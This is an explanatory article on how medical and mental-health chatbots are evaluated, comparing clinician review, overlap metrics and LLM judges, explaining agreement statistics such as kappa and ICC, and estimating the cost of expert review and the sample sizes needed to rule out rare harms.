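# Evaluating chatbots in high-stakes domains: expert review, automated metrics and the gap between them

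## Why judging a chatbot's answer is hard

A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text from patterns in a vast body of writing, will answer almost any question fluently. Many people now ask chatbots about their health, and *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 63% of Americans considered AI-generated health information at least somewhat reliable. Evaluating the quality of these answers matters most in high-stakes domains such as medicine and mental health, where a bad answer can injure the person who acts on it. Qualified professionals can read and rate the answers, or software can score them without anyone reading them, but the two methods often disagree.

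Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot what he can take for a sore knee. One answer explains that paracetamol and ibuprofen both relieve joint pain, recommends the lowest dose that works, suggests rest and ice, and advises him to see a doctor if the swelling lasts more than a week. Another recommends paracetamol, gives the same advice about rest and ice, and warns him against ibuprofen because it makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. Both answers are polite, well organised and free of false statements, but the first could put him in hospital because it leaves out the warning about ibuprofen.

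The NHS, Britain's public health service, tells patients on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin unless a doctor has agreed, and describes paracetamol as safe (*Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*). Even the better answer falls a little short of that guidance, because the NHS also warns that taking more than four 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours, for longer than a few days, may also slow clotting.

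The man with the sore knee cannot see any of this. He might notice a false statement if it contradicts something he already knows, but nothing in the text shows him that a warning is missing. DeLucia and colleagues point out that a patient who gets no sign of a gap will not look elsewhere to fill it. Good prose makes the problem worse. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes how people who screen new ideas for organisations mistake the polish of AI text for quality because polished text is easier to process.

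Lay readers may not notice when a medical answer is less accurate. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 to answer patients' questions from an online health forum and asked four physicians to judge each answer's accuracy. They then showed 96 members of the public a mix of AI and doctors' answers without naming the source. Readers called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice. Length, tone and reading difficulty did not differ significantly between the groups, so they gave readers no obvious way to spot the weaker answers. However, GPT-3 is several generations old, and the "low accuracy" group included many answers that the physicians had marked "maybe" rather than "no".

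A newer survey gives a more favorable picture of lay readers. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust, so people could partly tell good advice from bad. Yet between 11% and 36% of them accepted each piece of bad advice as accurate, with the lowest share for heartburn and the highest for a headache with disturbed vision, where a mistake could matter far more. People who felt confident about understanding health information did not differ significantly from others in their trust. Denecke and Gabarron judged which advice was inaccurate without a clinician's check, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

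### Harder to evaluate than to build

Developers now often say that evaluating a chatbot is harder than building one. In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, Abeysinghe and Circi (2024) call building one "trivial" and warn that this should not distract from the need to evaluate it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes practitioners who spent 60–80% of their development time on error analysis and evaluation. The claim conflates three separate difficulties: evaluation needs expertise that building no longer needs, it has to be repeated for every new version, and there is often no single right answer to check against.

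Judging whether a chatbot gives sound advice requires knowing what sound advice is. A developer with no training in psychology can make a mental health chatbot by writing a page of instructions for an existing model. Parks, Travers and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, found a bot on Character.AI that introduced itself as a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999. Abeysinghe and Circi ran into the problem of expertise with a less risky product, a chatbot that answers questions about long education reports. They asked an expert, with more than two years' experience of the reports, and a relative novice to rate its answers to 40 questions on a five-point scale. On simple recall questions, the expert gave a median correctness score of 2 and the novice gave 5. With only one rater of each kind, this is closer to an anecdote than a measurement, but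 it fits the concern that people who know less about a subject will rate a chatbot's answers more highly.

Experts can also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, the research engineer Florian Brand describes how test builders first hired undergraduates to write questions, then doctoral students, then specialists in each field. Now, when the model and the specialist disagree, the model sometimes turns out to be right.

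Evaluations also have to be repeated, which is a more mundane problem but perhaps a more expensive one. A developer can replace the model underneath a chatbot in an afternoon, and ratings of the old answers then no longer describe the current product. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation* (2025), a systematic review, calls health chatbots a "moving target" because both their output and the underlying model change. *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling* (Erkan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which the share of complete and accurate answers from ChatGPT-4 on managing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, rose from 45% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. Publication can take longer than such changes. *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) appeared in June 2026 with ratings of chatbot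 answers collected in March 2025. Each expert rating also costs dollars, while the answer itself costs a fraction of a cent.

Even if experts were free and models stopped changing, some questions would still have no single right answer. Erkan and colleagues asked two chatbots 40 common questions about warfarin, including whether patients can adjust their own dose. ChatGPT-4o firmly said no. Gemini 2.5 Flash also advised against it, but explained that some patients, after structured training and under a doctor's supervision, do test their blood at home and adjust the dose, a practice supported by good evidence. Gemini's answer is more complete and medically better, but some readers will misapply it, so the firm no is safer for a careless reader. Which answer deserves the higher score depends on who is reading, and a rater who sees only the text cannot know that.

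Khan and colleagues compared three chatbots' answers on whether someone taking warfarin may drink alcohol with an answer prepared by their own experts, which allowed one to two servings a day. One chatbot suggested one or two drinks occasionally, another no more than one a day, and the third referred the patient to a doctor without naming a limit. The raters gave all three 4 out of 5 for accuracy. For completeness, they gave the answer without a limit 3 and the other two 4. The prompt had asked for 50 to 100 words at a fifth-grade reading level, so some of the content the raters marked as missing had been left out to meet those requirements.

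### What exam scores leave out

A multiple-choice exam has none of these problems. It comes with an answer key, a computer can mark a thousand papers in a second, and a new model can take the same test the day it comes out. Language models do very well on such tests. Shekar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 beat the passing score on practice material for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. But such scores don't settle how good a chatbot's answers are.

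One reason is that an exam question supplies all the details needed to answer it, such as the patient's age, symptoms, history and medicines, and the candidate picks from a short list. Real patients often leave out important details, and a good doctor asks for them. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) examined four chatbots' replies to the kind of questions patients send, and the most common fault was a failure to take a history. A multiple-choice question cannot reveal that fault because it already includes the history. It also cannot reveal a missing warning, because the candidate only selects an answer and doesn't write one.

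Conversations add a further difficulty because the situation can change from one message to the next. A patient might not mention taking warfarin until the third message, or might push back or grow more distressed. Parks and colleagues note that tests built from one message and one response may miss what emerges over several turns, and exams involve no conversation at all.

Fixed tests also become less useful over time. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) explains that questions from public test sets leak into the text developers use to train new models, so a high score may partly reflect memory of the test. Scores also barely differ among the top models. According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, two leading models came out in the same week of February 2026 with tiny differences on the headline benchmarks, and those differences did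 not show which one to use.

Exams are still useful because a model that fails one lacks knowledge it needs. High scores are also consistent with what clinicians find when they read the answers. In Erkan and colleagues' study, clearly incorrect or potentially harmful recommendations were rare, while omitted safety warnings and oversimplified advice were among the main reasons for lower marks. This suggests that models mostly have the knowledge, and that exams measure the part of the job they already do well. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 deployments, some of them in healthcare, where systems did well on benchmarks but did not prove useful to the people involved. These cases establish that the problem occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

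### Three families of evaluation

Evaluators have three main options for judging open answers. In expert review, qualified professionals read and rate the answers. Overlap metrics measure how closely an answer matches, in wording or meaning, a reference answer that an expert has written or approved. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a chatbot's answers. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), human reviewers are slow, expensive and inconsistent; automated metrics may not track quality, and developers can game them; and LLM judges have biases and limited knowledge of specialist fields. Abeysinghe and Circi applied all three methods to the same education chatbot and found very little correlation between the results. They used GPT-3.5 to judge answers that GPT-3.5 had written, and its median correctness score was 4 or 5 for every type of question.

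How far to trust these scores depends on their reliability and validity. Scores are reliable if different raters, or the same rater on another day, give the same answer the same score. They are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure, such as safety for patients. Unreliable scores cannot be very valid, because much of what they record is noise, but highly reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of advice on recurrent mouth ulcers, reports agreement between reviewers of about 0.85 on scales where 1 is perfect, but warns that consistency between raters does not establish validity.

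A well-known result about empathy shows how a validity gap arises. In a 2023 study described by Quartz (2026), health professionals judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies to patients empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of physicians' replies on an internet forum. Readers later treated this as evidence about therapy, but the raters had scored single written replies, and no chatbot in the study had to follow up or keep someone's trust for weeks. Knowing an answer's source can also distort experts' ratings, as it did in a study by Shekar and colleagues. Three physicians who were told which answers came from the model rated the AI answers well below the doctors' on accuracy and completeness. The difference disappeared in a separate group of six who did not know the source.

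### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two clinicians each read the same 100 chatbot answers and mark every one as acceptable or not:

| | Clinician B accepts | Clinician B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
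| **Clinician A accepts** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **Clinician A rejects** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But two people who each accepted 90 answers at random, without reading them, would both accept about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject about 1 (0.1 × 0.1), and so would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get beyond chance, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

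kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. On the scale that Khan and colleagues use, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and higher values as almost perfect. The table shows why a kappa of 0.11 is less misleading here than 84% agreement. Of the 18 answers that at least one clinician rejected, both rejected only 2. If each clinician had instead accepted 50 of the 100 answers and they had still agreed on 84, they would have been expected to agree on only 50 by chance, and kappa would have been 0.68. Kappa therefore depends on how common bad answers are as well as on how well the raters judge, and a report is easier to interpret if it gives both kappa and percent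 agreement.

Variants of kappa handle other designs. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is more general, allowing any number of raters, missing ratings, and either categories or numbers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so again 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

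Alpha can differ widely within one study, depending on what the raters have to decide. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators at different levels of training compared physicians' answers to 70 medication questions with those of ChatGPT 3.5. They agreed almost completely that the physicians' answers were better (alpha 0.94), but much less on whether an answer contained a factual error (0.49). The beginner found errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%.

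Many studies that use numerical scores report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random noise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score chatbot responses on mental health using a shared rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. The ICCs were between 0.087 and 0.295, meaning that roughly 9% to 30% of the variation reflected the responses themselves. A low ICC can also occur when all the answers are about equally good, because there is little real difference to detect. The result also depends on which version of the ICC is used, since only some versions lower the score when one rater is consistently harsher than the others.

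Two other statistics are used mostly to compare an automated score with an expert's. The first, rank correlation (usually Spearman's or Kendall's), measures how closely the two scores agree on the order of the answers. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse. It ignores the size of the scores. If a clinician gives three answers 1, 3 and 5, and an LLM judge gives them 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3, the rank correlation is 1, although the judge has passed an answer that the clinician considers dangerous.

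The AUC (area under the curve) applies when the expert's verdict is yes or no, such as whether an answer is unsafe. It is the probability that the automated score rates a randomly chosen unsafe answer as worse than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. The best LLM judge that DeLucia and colleagues tested for spotting incomplete answers reached 0.66, which means it ordered pairs of complete and incomplete answers correctly about two times in three. Both statistics treat the expert's verdict as the truth, so a score that matched one clinician perfectly could still do badly when compared with the verdicts of a colleague who disagreed.

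## How clinicians review chatbot answers, and what it costs

Researchers test automated metrics against expert ratings, so flaws in how they gather those ratings carry over into anything that relies on them. One example comes from Rwanda, where community health workers deliver much of the frontline care with fairly narrow training. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could advise these workers as well as local nurses and doctors could. The team collected 5,609 usable questions from 101 of the workers, had local clinicians and five language models answer them, and paid senior doctors to rate the answers to 524 questions on 11 criteria. The models scored higher than the clinicians on every criterion. Whether they also gave better advice depends on choices that any such review involves,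 such as which questions to include and what to do when two raters disagree.

### Collecting the questions

The questions in a review should resemble the ones people will ask the chatbot. The questions in Rutunda and colleagues' study came closer to this than exam questions do, because health workers based them on the kinds of patients they see. But the workers had first learned, in a one-day workshop, to describe each case in a set order (situation, background, assessment and action taken) and to include details such as the patient's age. They then recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda, the local language. Six nurses screened the 7,143 recordings and rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, did not follow the format or lacked information a clinician would need.

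This screening made the test cleaner but also easier. Because the remaining questions were complete, the test could not measure whether a chatbot asks for missing details. The nurses did not record why they rejected each question, so nobody can tell from the data how many incomplete questions a chatbot would face in use.

Users of a live product write their questions without coaching. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took most of their questions from OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers physicians' clinical questions from the medical literature. They excluded follow-up questions and any that might identify a patient, and had a language model lightly rewrite the rest. Doctors may also take different questions to different tools, so a sample from one product's logs may favor that product.

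### Generating the answers

The researchers then put each question to every system, and often to human experts. The comparison is fair only if everyone has the same task, which is hard to arrange. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) ran a Kenyan study similar to the Rwandan one, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. They told five models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to draw on local guidelines, but told the clinicians to answer as if advising a frontline nurse, who would already know the basics.

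More than half of these clinicians had under a year's experience. They wrote by hand, typically spending 10 to 15 minutes on each case, and their median answer was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks were not equivalent, and that the clinicians' lower scores may partly reflect sensible advice for clinics with few resources. But the team also discarded 231 poor or incomplete clinician answers before drawing its sample, which probably raised the clinicians' scores.

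Preparing the answers for raters can also change them. The Rwandan clinicians could reply in English or Kinyarwanda, and GPT-4o, one of the five models being tested, translated their replies into the other language. The translation probably had little effect, because linguists checked it and clinicians who wrote in English scored no differently from those who wrote in Kinyarwanda.

Collecting one answer per question also hides how much a model's answers vary between runs. Feng and colleagues used settings that suppress this variation. This makes their results easier to reproduce, but people using the ordinary products may get a different answer each time.

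### Hiding the source

Shekar and colleagues found that doctors may rate an answer lower when they know a machine wrote it, so researchers try to hide the source from raters. *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, a study of advice on heart failure, used custom software to hide the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers for each rater. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* gave every answer the same font and layout, and none of its three raters reported recognising a model. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of bone stress injuries, also removed the references and the stock phrases that particular models use to open and close their answers.

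Removing citations from answers makes it harder for raters to recognise the model, but they then judge something different from what users see. Feng and colleagues randomly assigned about two-thirds of their raters to read plain text and the rest to read text with citations. OpenEvidence led in both groups.

Blinding is much harder when people wrote some of the answers. A rater who sees one 100-word answer beside five of several hundred words can guess which one a clinician wrote, and Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that some of their raters may have done so. Rutunda and colleagues do not mention blinding in their main text.

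*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), a study at an Israeli hospital, compared blinded and unblinded ratings of answers from GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence. Five physicians gave the models a median of 4 out of 5 in both conditions. The comparison can't isolate the effect of blinding, because the two conditions used different clinical questions and the physicians questioned the models themselves in the unblinded one.

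In the blinded stage, researchers trained in literature reviews wrote their own answers to the same questions, and the team gave all the answers a similar length, layout and style. The human answers scored slightly higher for reliability, clarity and new information, but there was no significant difference overall. This does not contradict the models' lead in Rwanda and Kenya, because these writers were not clinicians answering from memory. But it is what one would expect if length and layout explain part of that lead.

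### Choosing a rating form

On most forms, raters score answers on a scale. Rutunda and colleagues adapted their form from one Google used to evaluate its medical model Med-PaLM 2. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for agreement with medical consensus, understanding of the question, knowledge, reasoning, irrelevant content, omissions, severity of possible harm, likelihood of harm, clarity, fit with local conditions and demographic bias.

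Averaging such scores can hide the most important one. An answer that scored 5 on ten criteria and 1 for severity of harm would average 4.64, higher than any model's overall average in the Rwandan study. A developer who cares about safety therefore needs the distribution of the harm scores, especially the number of very low ones.

Some researchers rate chatbot answers with older tools. In *Can large language models be trusted?*, two clinicians used five of them to rate answers about depression around childbirth. The tools included DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging written information about treatments, and a four-point checklist from the medical journal *JAMA*, which gives credit for naming an author, sources, a date and any sponsor. These items make sense for a web page, but a chatbot's answer can be sound without meeting any of them, or meet all four and still leave out a warning about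 suicide risk.

Yes-or-no questions capture less detail but are closer to the decision a hospital has to make. The raters in the oncology study also recorded whether each answer contained fabricated information and whether a doctor could use it without editing.

Feng and colleagues instead showed raters two answers side by side and asked which was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. They cite evidence that such comparisons are more accurate than fixed rubrics in fields that demand expertise. But a comparison only ranks the answers, so one can win even if both would harm the patient.

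Studies would be easier to compare if they used the same evaluation form. Tam and colleagues proposed one, called QUEST, in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*. It groups the criteria under five headings: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety and harm, and trust and confidence. The bone stress study used a version of it.

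### Finding and preparing the raters

A licensed physician is not an expert on every medical question. The two raters in the depression study each had more than ten years' clinical experience, but mostly in obstetrics, with some research experience in maternal mental health. Feng and colleagues matched each question to a physician in the relevant specialty, which made recruitment much harder. OpenEvidence, which ran their survey, emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) finished it. Those 149 may differ from the rest, for instance by being keener on AI.

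Raters also need to agree on what the form means. "Omission of important information" could cover any missing detail or only one that might hurt the patient. Before the Kenyan raters began, six family physicians with 10 to 16 years of practice went through the criteria together and discussed any ratings that seemed unclear. The heart failure raters completed practice evaluations. Such training makes scores more consistent, but it can also lead a panel to share the organisers' view of a good answer.

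Even trained raters may skim. In Feng and colleagues' study, the median comparison took 127 seconds, and the team excluded those that took under 10 seconds. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a rater could read roughly 500 words once in that time, with none left to look anything up. In the Kenyan study, the wordiest model's median answer was twice that length.

### Settling disagreements

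One rater's mistake or mood can decide a score, so most reviews assign at least two raters to each answer. Rutunda and colleagues split six senior doctors into two groups, each with two raters and a supervisor. The raters first scored all the answers to a question separately, then met to discuss any criterion on which their scores differed by more than one point. The team dropped 18 of the 524 questions because the raters could not settle their differences, leaving 506.

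Dropping cases that experts disagree about simplifies the analysis, but it tends to remove ambiguous or unusual cases, where advice may matter most. Mwaniki and colleagues kept such cases by asking a third physician to decide. When two scores differed by a single point, they recorded the lower one, so a 4 and a 5 became a 4. This rule is cautious, but it lowers an answer's score when raters disagree, even if nothing is wrong with the answer.

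When raters discuss their scores until they are within a point of each other, the final scores no longer show how closely two doctors would agree on their own. A team that wants to measure reliability has to keep the scores raters gave independently before the discussion.

### Scores and length

When the Rwandan doctors rated answers in English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 out of 5, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model, 3.99. Across both languages, Gemini outscored the local general practitioners on every criterion, by 0.38 to 1.10 points and by 0.83 on average. Prompting in Kinyarwanda lowered the models' scores by about 0.15 points, except for Meditron, which produced nothing usable. Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging what chatbots can do now.

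Rutunda and colleagues note that the raters seemed to favour the models' structured, comprehensive answers over the clinicians' shorter ones. The scores are consistent with this. General practitioners averaged 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for avoiding omissions. The gap between clinicians and models on omissions was wider in Kenya, where clinicians scored 2.58 and the models scored 4.16 to 4.68. Yet the models' much longer answers scored about the same as the clinicians' for avoiding unnecessary content.

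Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern among chatbots. On accuracy and completeness, every system won more comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Length could be biasing the raters, or longer answers could contain more of what a doctor needs, and these studies cannot fully separate the two explanations. The ratings for omissions probably reflect real gaps in the clinicians' answers. But a doctor at a desk, filling in a form about what is missing, has good reason to favor a longer answer, while a health worker treating a sick child might prefer the 100-word one.

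### Two blinded reviews, two winners

Even large, blinded reviews can contradict each other. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a comparison that Eric Oermann and colleagues at the New York hospital system NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They tested three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, against two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on exam questions and on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians.

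After peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training, the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians. Three physicians from a blinded panel of 12 rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the general models again did better on most individual questions. The specialised tools did about as well as Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results.

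Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same summer. In their study, 149 physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate, and the other two models won roughly as often as they lost.

Each study took its real questions from a source that might favour the winner. Oermann's team used questions that physicians had put to a hospital version of ChatGPT, while Feng's used questions from OpenEvidence. The source of these questions cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies also disagreed on HealthBench questions, which both used. On those, OpenEvidence scored 62.6 out of 100 in Oermann's study, against 88 for GPT-5.2, but came out ahead in Feng's, though by a smaller margin than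 on its own users' questions. A panel of AI models judged the HealthBench answers in Oermann's study and physicians judged them in Feng's, so the choice of judge may matter as much as the choice of questions. The studies also used different versions of the models.

Commercial interests make both results harder to interpret. OpenEvidence accused Oermann's team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that team members had asked for access to the company's software to build a competing product. The team stands by its study and its disclosures. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the physicians, although none of the authors works for the company and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Neither study establishes which kind of tool gives better answers. A team without ties to either side could learn a good deal by having the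 same physicians rate answers to both sets of questions.

### What a review costs

The African studies are unusually open about money:

| Task | Price | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A model answers one question | $0.0035 in English, $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda | Rutunda and colleagues |
| A model answers one question | $0.008 to $0.017 | Mwaniki and colleagues |
| A clinician answers one question | $3.80 (nurse) or $5.43 (general practitioner) | Rutunda and colleagues |
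| A clinician answers one question | $3.35 | Mwaniki and colleagues |
| A senior doctor carries out one assessment | $9.17 | Rutunda and colleagues |

At these prices, checking an English answer costs about 2,600 times as much as producing it. The total for a review is roughly:

cost = cases × systems × versions × raters × price per rating

For the Rwandan study this gives 524 × 6 × 1 × 2 × $9.17, or nearly $58,000, counting the clinicians as a sixth system. The true figure may be much lower, because Rutunda and colleagues paid $9.17 per "question–answer pair" but also describe the 524 questions, each with up to six answers, as 524 pairs. If the fee covered all the answers to a question, one rating cost about $1.53 and the whole review cost under $10,000.

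Physicians' wages also add to the cost of review. A typical comparison in Feng and colleagues' study took 127 seconds, in which a US physician paid an assumed $150 an hour would earn about $5.30. A careful check against guidelines could take several times as long.

Rutunda and colleagues used the study's $9.17 fee to estimate the cost of monitoring a chatbot across Rwanda. If each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question on each of 240 working days a year, and a doctor checked every answer for a tenth of that fee, the cost would be 60,000 × 240 × $0.917, or more than $13 million a year. At the full fee, it would be about $132 million. If the $9.17 covered six ratings, both totals would be one-sixth as large.

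The estimate assumes that someone checks every answer, which would be necessary to catch each bad answer before it reached a patient. A random sample is enough to estimate the average score. Checking 1% of answers at the full fee would cost about $1.3 million a year, and a few hundred answers would give a fair estimate.

### Ruling out rare harm

A few hundred answers are not enough to show that serious harm is rare. If one answer in 1,000 could seriously injure a patient, a random sample of 3,000 answers has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of these. If reviewers read 3,000 answers and find no serious harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When an event does not occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

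Paying two raters $9.17 per answer each to read 3,000 answers costs about $55,000 for one version of one chatbot. A developer who released a new version every month and repeated the review each time would spend about $660,000 a year.

A limit of 0.1% may still be too loose, because at 60,000 questions per working day it allows up to 60 seriously harmful answers. To lower the limit to one a day, reviewers would have to read 180,000 answers without finding any serious harm, at a cost of about $3.3 million per version.

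The limit also depends on the raters noticing the harm. If they miss half of the dangerous answers, finding none in 3,000 supports a limit of only 0.2%. A second rater helps catch missed harms but does not enlarge the sample. For the same $55,000, single raters could read 6,000 different answers and lower the limit to 0.05%, if they caught every harm. The sample also has to be drawn at random from real use, so a set of screened and coached questions does not qualify. If the raters find even one serious harm among the 3,000 answers, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%.

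Published reviews are far smaller than this. The Rwandan study kept 506 questions, so even if reviewers had found no unsafe answers from a model, its true rate of unsafe answers could still have been as high as about 0.6%. At the university hospital in Lausanne, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, used software to score models on as many as 3,687 documents for tasks with a clear right answer. Clinicians had to read the translations and patient-friendly summaries, so the study used only 20 letters for translations and 14 for summaries. Small samples can catch common faults. The clinicians found invented content in 55% of one model's translations, and 20 letters were enough to reject that model. But if they had found no faults in a model's 20 translations, it could still have made faults in up to about one in seven letters.

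### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the raters' fees. In Rwanda, nurses earned about $0.48 for each question they screened, and linguists about $1.13 for each one they reviewed. These fees and the clinicians' fees for writing answers total between $30,000 and $39,000 for the whole dataset, which could be more than the ratings cost. The team also bought smartphones for the health workers, paid for their travel to the workshops and built its own software for recording, checking and answering questions. The health workers received no pay for their time. A developer can reuse the questions to review later versions of a chatbot, which spreads these costs over more reviews, at least until medical guidelines or users' habits change.

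Recruitment, training, meetings to settle disagreements and statistical analysis all add to the cost of a review. Results can also take a long time to appear. The Kenyan raters finished in under four weeks, in August 2025, but their results did not appear until July 2026. Feng and colleagues say the cost of collecting new ratings for each update makes it hard to keep comparisons like theirs current.

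Doctors' time may be harder to find than the money. In the American study, a comparison took 127 seconds. If checking one answer took as long, checking answers to the 60,000 daily questions in the Rwandan estimate would take about 2,100 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 265 doctors, in a health system that is considering chatbots partly because expert advice is scarce.

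## How far clinicians agree with one another

Hiring a second doctor to rate each answer doubles the fee, and the two ratings often differ. If experts disagree, even a perfect automated metric will seem to make mistakes when compared with their ratings.

Suppose two doctors each mark 100 answers as acceptable or not, and disagree on 20 of them. A metric gives each answer one verdict, so on those 20 it can match only one of the doctors. It can therefore match at most 90% of the doctors' verdicts, which is all of those on the other 80 answers and half of those on the 20. The doctors match each other on only 80% of the answers, so a metric that does as well as a second doctor still has room to improve. But these ratings can't be used to show that a metric is more than 90% accurate. A metric more accurate than both doctors would lose marks whenever it was right and they were both wrong.

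The choice of clinician can also affect how lenient an LLM judge appears. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compares four LLM judges with two clinicians on 50 chatbot answers. The clinicians agreed on 74% of the answers, for a kappa of 0.47. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the evidence of leniency was weaker when they were compared with the other. A team that used only the less strict clinician might have concluded that the judges were about right.

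### What physicians disagree about

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made for HealthBench. For each judgement, a physician read a chatbot's answer and decided whether it met one criterion, such as urging the user to get emergency care. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion.

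Because the clinicians said yes 77% of the time, they would have disagreed on only about 35% of cases by chance (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They actually disagreed on 22.5%, so kappa is roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36, which counts as fair agreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variation in the verdicts into three parts. The physician's identity accounts for 2.4%, so few physicians were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because answers met some criteria more often than others. Two physicians can agree that an answer fails a demanding criterion, so this share does not measure disagreement. The remaining 81.8% is variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains.

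Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this remainder to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and to plain inconsistency. That overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the answer itself. Some answers are better than others, and when both physicians notice, that variation also ends up in the remainder.

The rate of disagreement roughly shows how the remainder divides. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, two verdicts have a variance of 0.5 when they differ and 0 when they match. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 62% of the total variance (0.225 × 0.5, or 0.113, out of 0.181). Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 60 points for disagreement over particular cases. The other 22 points or so of the remainder are probably real differences between answers that both physicians saw.

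Very little predicted which cases the physicians would dispute. Borgohain and Mariathas found no significant difference between any two of the 26 medical specialties they compared. Longer answers were not disputed significantly more often. A statistical model that used simple features such as length predicted disputes only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.58), and models that used a numerical summary of the whole text did no better than chance. So developers cannot easily tell in advance which answers need a second opinion.

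Physicians disagreed most on borderline answers. The method partly produces this pattern, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of positive verdicts, and a share near one half means that physicians disagreed. When they left each verdict out of its own quality score, the effect remained but explained only about 3% of the variation. The evidence that physicians agree more on answers that aren't borderline is stronger for good answers than for bad ones. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases in the group with almost entirely positive verdicts, but on 38.5% in the lowest group, where fewer than half the verdicts were positive.

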